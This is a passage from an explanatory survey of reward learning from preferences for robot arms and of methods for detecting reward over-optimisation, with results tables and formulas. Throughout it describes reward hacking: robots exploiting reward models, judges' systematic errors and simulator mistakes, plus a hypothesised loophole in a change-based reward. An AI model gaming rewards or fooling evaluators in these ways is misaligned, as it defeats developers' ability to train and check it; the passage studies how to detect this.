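The coding results give some reason to expect a weaker effect from longer or more vivid descriptions. In the coding study, the spread depended on whether the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, and a captioning model's training is unlikely to present a long description as cheating. Inventing evidence to support an answer is closer to the deception in that study, so it is the more useful behaviour to test first.

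## Robots

Each action a robot takes changes the situation it acts in next. If the gripper nudges a cup while reaching for it, every later movement has to account for the cup's new position. A comparison of two attempts therefore covers a long chain of actions, and a person's choice between them doesn't show which actions mattered. Training also takes the robot into situations that weren't in any of the compared attempts. Both problems also occur in simulation, but a real robot that exploits its reward can break things.

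### From comparisons to a working arm

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka robot arm to move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. They started with 148 demonstrations of varying quality and also used 128 attempts by the robot. Annotators watched videos of two attempts side by side and chose between them.

In the usual version of this method, annotators choose the better attempt overall. The reward model scores each moment, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the totals:

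$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o^A_t)-\sum_t r(o^B_t)\Big)$$

Here o_t is what the cameras record at time t. Fitting the reward model constrains only each attempt's total score. If attempt B lost the comparison because the robot dropped the toast, the model could lower the score at the moment of the drop, spread the reduction over the whole attempt, or lower the score of a harmless movement just before the drop. Other comparisons help determine which moments should score lower, because the same movements recur in attempts that end differently.

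Torne and colleagues show one attempt at setting a table in which a reward model fitted to overall preferences assigned credit to the wrong moment. It produced a large spike in reward near the end, when the robot was not completing any major part of the task.

Adding up scores can also reward delay. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each second it holds the toast over the plate and 10 points for releasing it, which ends the attempt. Waiting 30 seconds before releasing it earns 40 points, four times as much as releasing it immediately. Developers can prevent this by subtracting points for each second that passes or by giving later rewards less weight.

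In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would now try many actions and repeat those with high predicted reward, but trials on a real arm are slow. Torne and colleagues instead added each recorded attempt's scores to its instruction, then trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to reproduce the attempt. At test time, the instruction specifies high scores. In the full method, the robot makes new attempts, annotators compare them, and the cycle repeats.

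The robot will reach situations that people's comparisons did not cover, however many comparisons they make. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to an unfamiliar situation, about 63% of attempts with 100 actions will reach at least one. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by favouring situations that the reward model overrates. Torne and colleagues' method reduces this effect because it imitates recorded actions, but an instruction to achieve scores far above any in the data could still produce unpredictable behaviour.

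### People as judges

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) needed fewer human comparisons than earlier methods. It let the agent explore before anyone compared its behaviour, and it rescored stored experience whenever the reward model changed. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested PEBBLE on six simulated tasks. Although the simulator's true reward determined every preference, PEBBLE's success rate at the end of training averaged 51% across the tasks and was only 5% for opening a window.

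For the toast task, Torne and colleagues asked annotators to name their own criteria, such as speed, hygiene or damage to the toast, and to choose a winner on each. Annotators gave about 1,477 answers on 295 pairs, under 41 labels. A single reward model receives the criterion as text and returns a score for it, so what it learns from answers labelled "fast" can also apply to "speed".

They tested each method 20 times per task on the real arm. The table gives success rates in percent.

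| Training | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Imitation, with successful robot attempts added | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Separate criteria | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

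In the fourth row, the important control, annotators made 1,492 overall comparisons for the toast task, about as many as the number of separate answers, yet the robot succeeded in only 10% of attempts. Torne and colleagues explain that overall choices were ambiguous because one attempt might use the gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast.

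The advantage was much smaller in a simulated task of putting two objects into the right containers. Separate criteria led to 84% success and overall preferences to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. Success fell to 18% when the separate scores were averaged into one number, but this version also used a different training algorithm. Torne and colleagues suggest that combining criteria into one score makes reward hacking more likely, but they did not measure hacking.

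Keeping the criteria separate also let the robot combine behaviours. In another simulated task, the demonstrations showed fast and slow ways of placing a nut on the left peg but only slow ways of placing it on the right. The policy trained on separate criteria reached the right peg in 253 steps, compared with 392 for the policy trained on a larger number of overall preferences.

### Vision-language models as judges

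*RL-VLM-F* (2024) replaced the human annotator with a vision-language model that received two images and a written goal. Three papers from 2026 propose different improvements.

Wu and colleagues focused on comparisons that vision-language models couldn't judge. They tested five models on pairs of frames from the same demonstration. When the frames were one to five steps apart, the models gave no preference 76% of the time, and 62% of the preferences they did give were correct. When the frames were more than 30 steps apart, the models gave no preference 28% of the time, and almost all the preferences they gave were correct.

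SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict how likely the judge is to answer. It multiplies that probability by how much an answer should reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and favours pairs with a high product. To reach 30% success at opening a drawer, SPEAR needed 960 questions and RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. They received 676 and 729 usable answers respectively, so SPEAR needed fewer questions mainly because fewer went unanswered.

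Across six simulated tasks, SPEAR had a success rate of 88.9%, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F. Wu and colleagues also ran SPEAR on a real Mobile ALOHA robot, which learned to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball after 500 to 720 comparisons per task. They report that training converged but give no success rates for the real robot.

The judge also made systematic mistakes with RL-VLM-F's original prompt. It tended to favour the second image and sometimes attributed a feature of one image to the other. Having the judge describe each image separately before comparing them largely removed these errors. Wu and colleagues' later tests of SPEAR's components used a simulated judge whose errors were random. A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors, but random ones tend to average out over many comparisons, so those tests provide little evidence about reward hacking.

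*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), which is unrelated to the video method CORE, combines two rewards. A language model writes the first as a short program, such as one that measures the distance from a hammer to a nail. The second is learned from Gemini 2.0 Flash's comparisons of videos and covers what the program leaves out. Gemini's comparisons also determine which of several candidate programs to use.

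CoRe averaged 99.0% success on seven simulated tasks with 500 comparisons per task, while RL-VLM-F averaged 56.8% with 5,000. Each CoRe comparison used more images, so the total number of images fell by a smaller factor, from 10,000 to 4,000. On the hammer task, the success rate was 54% with the written program alone, 49% with the learned reward alone and 98% with both.

These results relied on imperfect judgments from Gemini. When comparing pairs of videos, it chose the attempt closer to completion 51.5% of the time, chose the other 15.0% of the time and gave no preference for the rest. When it stated a preference, it was right 77% of the time.

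Ni, Lu and Cai made the robot arm transparent in the simulated images they used to train the reward models. A transparent arm can't block the camera's view of an object, as the simulated hand did in 2017. But because the images don't show the arm, the reward models can't penalise it for hitting something unless the collision moves a visible object. Real cameras record the arm, so developers can't use this solution directly on physical robots.

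*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for change between states to the usual score for each state. The state score can shift as the reward model learns from new comparisons, and it fails on tasks such as moving clockwise around a ring, where no state is closest to the goal. A second model therefore compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and gives +1 for progress, −1 for a setback and 0 when its prediction is uncertain. The final reward is the average of the two scores.

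VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both reached 100% success on all five simulated manipulation tasks. VLM-AR3L's improvements came in Minecraft, where success at milking a cow rose from 50% to 95%. The change score has a possible loophole that Chen and colleagues did not test. A robot might move forward quickly enough to earn +1, then retreat slowly enough to get 0, and repeat. If the reward were the difference between two state scores, the gain and loss would cancel over the round trip.

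The three papers report very different results for RL-VLM-F. Its success rate at opening a drawer was 34% in Wu and colleagues' tests and 100% in the other two papers. Wu and colleagues used a different judge and averaged over the last part of training, while Chen and colleagues reported the best checkpoint. Improvements over RL-VLM-F in one paper therefore can't be compared directly with those in another.

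### A reward model for many robots

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on more than a million recorded attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot. The model is meant to work on new tasks without new comparisons. For a successful attempt, it learns to predict progress, with a target of t/T at frame t of T. This target doesn't suit failed attempts, which may make progress and then lose it, so the model also learns from pairs of attempts.

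Nobody had to judge these pairs. Some rank a successful attempt above a failed one. Others rank an attempt at the requested task above an attempt at a different task, or a normal video above one partly played in reverse. All the videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The method learns from comparisons, but most of them reflect success at a task rather than people's tastes.

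The table shows what each kind of training added on unfamiliar robots and scenes. The time correlation measures how steadily scores rise during successful attempts. The ranking score measures how well final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Training | Time correlation | Ranking | Success score minus failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
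| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score doubles, but the time correlation hardly changes. A reward that only counted elapsed time would have a perfect time correlation and still give a robot the maximum score for standing still. Developers should therefore also test a robot reward on failed attempts.

Liang and colleagues tested the reward on a real robot arm controlled by π0, a predecessor of π0.5. They used DSRL, which leaves π0's parameters unchanged and learns which starting noise to give it. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task within 45 minutes, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With another reward model, RoboReward, the success rates were 55% and 20%, respectively.

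RoboReward's errors are the clearest example here of a learned reward misdirecting a real robot. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt as a success, and training reinforced the mistake. The robot still improved on the one-stage task, so the reward was somewhat useful. Liang and colleagues don't report how many successes were false or plot the proxy reward against real success, so the extent of the hacking is unknown.

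The next table compares the evidence for the newer methods.

| Method | Source of comparisons | Number of comparisons | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform Preference Learning | People | 239–325 pairs per real task | 84% on object rearrangement | 75%, four tasks |
| SPEAR | Vision-language model | 500–720 per real task | 88.9%, six tasks | Not measured |
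| CoRe | Vision-language model | 150–500 per simulated task | 99.0%, seven tasks | 80%, three tasks |
| VLM-AR3L | Vision-language model | – | 100%, five tasks | Not tested |
| Robometer | Automatically built pairs | Drawn from over 1 million attempts | – | 85% and 70%, two tasks |

CoRe trained its policies entirely in simulation and ran only the finished versions on hardware. The other three methods with real-robot experiments used attempts by the real robot during training.

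### Training diffusion policies and vision-language-action models

Many robot policies are now diffusion or flow models that generate short sequences of movements. In Torne and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 generates 16 actions at a time, and the robot carries out eight of them before the model generates more. For these policies, reinforcement learning has to divide credit among the denoising steps that produce each sequence as well as among the robot's movements over time.

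*FDPP* (2025) starts with a diffusion policy that can already do a task. It fits a reward model to comparisons, fine-tunes the policy by reinforcement learning, and uses a KL penalty to preserve the original skill. *GRAPE* (2024) applies a form of DPO to complete attempts by a vision-language-action model. This is possible because the laws of physics are the same under both policies and cancel from the ratio:

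$$\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here τ is the whole attempt, s_t the situation at time t and a_t the action. Developers can therefore calculate the ratio without a model of how objects move, although diffusion policies require approximate action probabilities. But the sum includes every action in a losing attempt, so if a robot performs 99 good actions and then drops the cup, the update lowers the probability of all 100. This is partly offset when the winning attempt contains the same good actions. GRAPE also divides tasks into stages to give more detailed feedback.

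The direction of the KL penalty affects how many ways of doing a task the trained policy keeps. The usual *reverse* penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), increases little when the policy abandons an option. For example, if the reference model grasps a cup from the left or the right equally often, the penalty for always grasping from the left is only 0.69 nats. The *forward* penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's actions instead of the trained policy's, and it grows without limit as the trained policy's probability of grasping from the right approaches zero.

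With the forward penalty, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the left-hand grasp earns 0.5 more reward and β is 0.1. The reverse penalty leaves the right-hand grasp with 0.7% of attempts, as in the 148-to-1 example, while the forward penalty leaves it with 9%. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces the 9% to 1%, so the forward penalty slows the narrowing without preventing it. GX-Chen and colleagues similarly argue that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction.

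The forward penalty equals the ordinary imitation loss on actions sampled from the reference model, plus a constant, so developers can approximate it by continuing to train on such actions during reinforcement learning. This could help preserve alternatives like the 24 routes in Longhini and colleagues' task. Alternatives matter because a robot that can grasp a cup from only one side may fail when something blocks that side.

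### Rewards that depend on the wrong feature

Reward models for robots also learn shortcuts. Tien and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with very low error on held-out comparisons could still produce poor policies, because they relied on features that correlated with success but didn't cause it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving reasons for preferences could prevent this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*.

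Their simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task the larger cube always had the same colour, so a reward model could use either size or colour to predict the choice. They then swapped the colours. The table gives percentage accuracy for reward models trained on images.

| Training | Pick up, original colours | Pick up, swapped | Pull, original colours | Pull, swapped |
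|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 83.3 | 16.7 | 100 | 5.3 |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 86.7 | 53.3 | 100 | 58.7 |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 98.0 | 96.0 | 100 | 98.0 |

The model trained only on the pulling task made no errors on the original colours and was wrong almost every time after the swap.

Hwang and colleagues' method represents an attempt as a list of numbers φ and the reason, "the cube is larger", as another list ψ. It separates out the part of φ that points in the same direction as ψ:

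$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi$$

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only this part, so the stated reason has to account for the choice. The version in the table adds a term that penalises any difference in reward from the rest of φ. The formula alone doesn't stop the network from encoding colour in the same direction as "larger", but the training tasks discourage this because the larger cube is red in two of them and blue in the other two. This variety also helps when no reasons are given, but much less (second row).

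The method still helped when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. In a version that used object positions instead of images, accuracy at picking up the cube after the swap was 78% with a quarter of the reasons and 82% with all of them, compared with 54% for an ordinary model trained on that task alone. Policies trained on the improved rewards also succeeded more often. But a program supplied every preference and reason, and the reasons were always correct, whereas people's explanations may be incomplete or wrong. Hwang and colleagues also haven't yet tested the method on a real robot.

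Ni, Lu and Cai trained a simulated robot to hammer a nail, rewarding it only for completing the task. The robot sometimes struck the nail with the hammer's handle. They call this reward hacking, but do not report how often it happened. Comparisons that favour proper use of the hammer could correct this if the judge can see which part of the hammer hits the nail.

### Errors in the simulator

Policies can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. Some developers train robots inside a *learned simulator*, a model that predicts what the cameras will record after each action. If it wrongly predicts that a loose grip will hold a cup, a policy can learn to use that grip. The reward model may be right that the predicted video shows a success, but the real robot drops the cup. The title of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* refers to this problem. A better reward model wouldn't solve it, so developers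 need to compare the simulator's predictions with results on real robots.

Ordinary simulators have errors too. Ni, Lu and Cai moved policies from simulation to a real UR5 arm without further training and ran each one 20 times. CoRe's success rate fell from 90% to 80% with the hammer and from 100% to 90% with the drawer. RL-VLM-F's fell from 100% to 65% with the drawer. The policies may have exploited errors in the simulator, but the drops could also have come from errors in locating objects, since the real system had to estimate their positions from camera images. Researchers could separate these causes by repeating the simulated trials with the same position errors and measuring how much of the drop remains.

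### When the machine is real

A robot with a wrong reward may break a plate before anyone notices the error, and the damage can't be deleted like a bad image. Someone then has to replace the plate and reset the scene. Even in Liang and colleagues' "automatic" experiments, a person put the objects back after each attempt.

Video also doesn't capture much of what makes a movement safe. A drawer may look the same whether the robot opened it gently or almost tore off the handle. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grip stability, and that they did not train it to recognise safety-critical states. More videos of the same kind would not supply the missing force and grip measurements.

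Asking people to judge how carefully a robot handles objects can help when the difference is visible. Torne and colleagues found that robots trained only on success put plates in the right places but often dropped them. When annotators also judged carefulness and damage in the table-setting task, the resulting policy was more successful. However, the paper doesn't report counts of dropped plates or force measurements, so the size of any safety benefit is unclear.

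Robometer can also monitor robots for failures. On 100 recorded attempts by a real arm, 70 of them failures, it detected failures with an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. F1 accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, so detecting them afterward is too late to prevent them. A monitor that uses the same reward model that trained the policy may also miss the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

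Wu and colleagues saw their real robot make unsafe contact, including pushing hard against handles. They describe this as a danger of unrestricted exploration, so it may not have involved reward hacking. Their safeguards kept the arm inside a safe area, limited each movement to 2 centimetres and subtracted a small penalty when an obstacle blocked a movement. The fixed limits apply whatever the reward model predicts, but a policy could still learn to push harder if doing so earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty. They did not run the robot with and without each safeguard, so their experiment can't show how much any of them reduced dangerous contact.

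## Measuring over-optimisation and deciding when to stop

Proxy reward can keep rising after a policy has started to get worse, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training. Human judgements would be a better guide, but collecting them at dozens of points in a run is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of text answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

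Gao and colleagues used smaller reward models as proxies for a larger gold model. They optimised answers against each proxy, either by picking the best of n samples or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. As KL divergence from the initial policy grew, gold reward rose and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising.

### Two curves and their peaks

Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward over the initial policy is

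$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning respectively. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.) A higher α means faster early gains, and a higher β means that over-optimisation cancels them sooner.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

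$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

The table works through one invented example of each.

| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.3 nats | 7.4 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 25 nats | 55 nats |

Whatever the values of α and β, the gain falls to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Both curves are fairly flat near the top. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 91% of the best possible gain for best-of-n and 95% for reinforcement learning, while continuing to twice the peak's KL divergence keeps 83% and 92%. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore stop early.

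For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. With poor labels, the peak can come at a much smaller n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment with 25% label noise in which results got worse once n exceeded 16.

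Larger proxies had a lower β, and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

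Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve similar gains, so a safe KL limit for one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why true reward falls

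Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Selecting for a high proxy score then favours quality and lucky noise equally, so each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of true reward. True reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A fall requires errors that get worse as outputs move away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to such errors.

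Retraining the proxy on newer outputs should therefore delay the fall. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) supports this with simulations, also using a gold model, in which over-optimisation shrank with each round of retraining.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks outputs perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then improve. A drop in true reward at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the best checkpoint has passed.

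The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that people would notice. The gold model can't reproduce cases where people are fooled, as they were by the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, so p describes how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. If developers collect M comparisons and let the policy move K nats from a reference policy that ignores reward,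 the average gain Δ satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound is the lower of two limits. The first comes from drift, because a policy within K nats of the reference can shift only a limited amount of probability to high-reward responses. For any t > 0, its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. In this model the comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the most a policy can do is pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The 1 in the formula accounts for prompts where no compared response is suitable or better than average.

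With p = 0.01, the data set these ceilings:

| Comparisons, M | Ceiling on the gain | KL divergence beyond which more drift can't raise the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats |

Each tenfold increase in data raises the ceiling by only about 0.6σ. A run that stops at a KL divergence of 2 nats can gain at most 2σ, whether it has 10,000 comparisons or a million. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

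To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N selection could reach with each proxy. They then fitted several functions of M to these peaks. R² is the share of the variation in the peaks that a function explains.

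| Function of M | R², 0.6-billion proxy, clean labels |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

This is good evidence that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence for the square root, because log M fits almost as well. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). The square root had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies and clean labels.

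Applying the formula to a real run is harder. Nobody has measured p, and raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 has the same effect on the ceiling as collecting ten times as many comparisons. The formula also levels off instead of falling, so it can't show where a particular run will peak. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold reward at every N, which developers without a gold model can't do. Their experiments only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged model, without using human labels or training any policies.

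### Nearest equivalents for images, video and robots

Both studies used text, and no published study appears to relate true reward to KL divergence and the number of comparisons for images, video or robots. The closest image results plot quality against training steps or proxy reward. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the outside judges' scores peaked while the proxy was still rising. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) tracks other measures while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score. With the paper's own training method, those measures held up until the aesthetic score reached about 7, then declined slightly. For video, Su and colleagues found that motion fell as a fixed reward rose, but their results cover only a few checkpoints.

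*CriticHack* (2026) comes closest for robots. It measures outcomes directly from the simulator's state, which serves as a true reward. It reports cases in which task success rises while one kind of failure becomes more common, so a developer tracking only the success rate would see no peak and no reason to stop training.

Developers can't simply apply KL limits from text models, such as 7 nats, to image generators. They usually calculate a diffusion or flow model's KL divergence over the whole denoising path. That value can't be lower than the KL divergence between the distributions of finished images, and it may be much higher, because two paths can differ and still end in similar images. Developers therefore have to find an image generator's peak by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training.

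### Checkpoints and held-out evaluators

The first step is to save the reference model and then a checkpoint at regular intervals. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so evenly spaced checkpoints were also evenly spaced in d, the square root of KL divergence. This spacing suits a curve plotted against d. Long intervals can miss the peak. Hong and colleagues' run on HPS began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, so a developer who saved every 1,000 steps would have had one checkpoint before the collapse and the next well after it.

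Next, the developer generates outputs from every checkpoint using the same set of new prompts, then plots the proxy reward alongside scores from several held-out evaluators. The usual warning sign is a proxy reward that rises while the other scores fall. *MIRA* (2025) treats a sharp rise in reward with extra sampling steps as a sign of hacking, but extra steps can also improve images, and the developer can tell the two apart only by using another evaluator.

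Held-out evaluators can share the proxy's blind spots, so a fall in a held-out score is more informative than a rise. Developers can reduce the problem by choosing evaluators whose training data and underlying networks differ from the proxy's, and by including measures of specific faults, such as lost motion in video or flat intonation in speech. They can also test the evaluators beforehand, because one that can't tell clean images from defective ones, or that scores generated clips above real ones, will not detect those problems during training.

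Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score also optimises that score a little. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the highest score will be above the true average by about 1.9 standard errors. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites a related finding that an evaluator calibrated on single images can still be wrong about the images a search selects. Rescoring the chosen checkpoint on a second set of prompts, with an evaluator not used to choose it, gives a fairer estimate.

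### Checking the judge at each stage

An automatic judge that is accurate before training can become less accurate as the policy learns to exploit its errors, so people need to check it again on outputs from later checkpoints. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, did this for language models that write programs to animate physical scenes, such as a ball rolling off a ramp. Three vision-language models watched each animation and answered a checklist of questions about it, and their majority vote determined the reward. A fourth vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and human judges both evaluated the test animations. The table shows the results for a model with seven billion parameters.

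| Stage | Passed by the judge | Passed by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| After supervised training | 4.4% | 6.1% | 88.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |

Wang and colleagues take the steady agreement as evidence that the model did not hack its reward. The 100% agreement for the untrained model adds little to that evidence, because almost none of its videos were playable. High agreement is easy to reach when most outputs fail. If people passed 15.8% of outputs after reinforcement learning, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them on the other 84.2%.

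That comparison is only rough, because the percentages can't all refer to the same set of outputs. After supervised training, the judge passed 4.4% of outputs and people passed 6.1%, so they could have disagreed on at most 10.5%. But the reported agreement of 88.2% implies that they disagreed on 11.8%.

The pass rates are better evidence. If the model had learned to fool the judge, the judge should have passed more animations than people did, but people passed more. People's pass rate also rose more after reinforcement learning, by 9.7 percentage points compared with 6.7 for the judge. However, the judge could still be passing some bad animations if it also rejects enough good ones to keep its pass rate below people's.

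A more direct test is to track what share of the videos the judge passes are rejected by people. Wang and colleagues report that the judge passed 721 videos from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and that people rejected 108 of them (15%). An increase in this share from one checkpoint to the next would suggest hacking, even if overall agreement stayed the same.

The study has other limits. Its test judge belongs to the same family as Qwen3-VL, one of the three models that supplied the reward, so the two may make similar mistakes. Two annotators did the checking, and on DeepSeek-R1's videos they agreed only 87% of the time before discussing their differences. Checking one model took about 30 hours, so Wang and colleagues covered all three stages only for the smaller of their two models.

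### Blind comparisons with the reference model

The most direct check is to show people one output from the trained policy and one from the reference model for the same prompt, in random order and unlabelled. The comparison has to include the reference model to show whether training improved the outputs. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared only three trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each trained with a different method. Eight people who did not know the methods judged images for prompts from a pool of 30. They preferred Xu and colleagues' method 51.4% of the time, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%, but these figures don't show whether they would have preferred any of the three to the original model.

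Xu and colleagues conclude that their higher reward was not just over-optimisation. The panel's votes suggest that their method produced better images than the other two methods, but the comparison did not include the original generator, so all three versions could have been worse than it. The paper also doesn't report the number of votes or any margins of error. Several votes on the same prompt give less information than the same number of votes on different prompts. If the evaluators had agreed completely on every prompt, the 51.4% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

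A comparison of two models needs about 400 independent votes to measure a preference to within five percentage points, and about 100 to within ten. Tests on real robots are often much smaller. A robot that succeeds in 17 of 20 attempts has a measured success rate of 85%, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points, so 20 attempts can't reliably distinguish neighbouring checkpoints.

People can also share the proxy's errors. They may prefer an attractive face that the prompt didn't ask for, or miss a fault that the camera doesn't show. These cases are easier to find when raters are asked separately whether the output follows the prompt, whether it contains a defect and which output they prefer. Replacing people with a stronger model doesn't give a definitive answer either, because such models can disagree, as they did about Yang and colleagues' HPSv3-trained generator.

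A second useful comparison is with the reference model using best-of-N selection. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* describes experiments by Wang and Ying in which the advantage of trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium over the original shrank or reversed when the original's best image was selected from many samples. The same measure chose and scored the images, which favours selection. But if a developer could get the same quality by generating a few more images and keeping the best, there is less reason to accept the risks of further training.

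### Diversity, drift and the highest-scoring outputs

Comparing single outputs can't reveal diversity collapse, because the same good picture can win every time. Developers need to generate many outputs for each prompt and measure how much they differ. In *WTF?!* (2026), which presents a training method for image generators, HPSv2 increased by 0.023 when the weight on the reward rose from 10 to 40, while two measures of diversity, based on the image-comparison networks DreamSim and CLIP, fell by 0.022 and 0.013. Such measures can miss a loss of variety in features that the networks barely encode, and can count random defects as variety. Looking at the images side by side also helps, as does counting features that matter for the product, such as the ages and skin tones of the people shown.

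KL divergence is useful for comparing checkpoints from one run, but it can be low even when the model has changed significantly. If the share of images with a particular fault rises from 1% to 5% and nothing else changes, KL divergence increases by only about 0.04 nats. It can also increase through changes that do not affect quality.

Reviewers can best find the cause of a suspicious rise in score by inspecting the highest-scoring outputs, where an exploit should be most common. Outputs on which the proxy and a held-out evaluator disagree most are also worth checking. Reviewers can still miss exploits they don't know to look for, and the top few dozen images may all show the same exploit while a second one appears further down the list.

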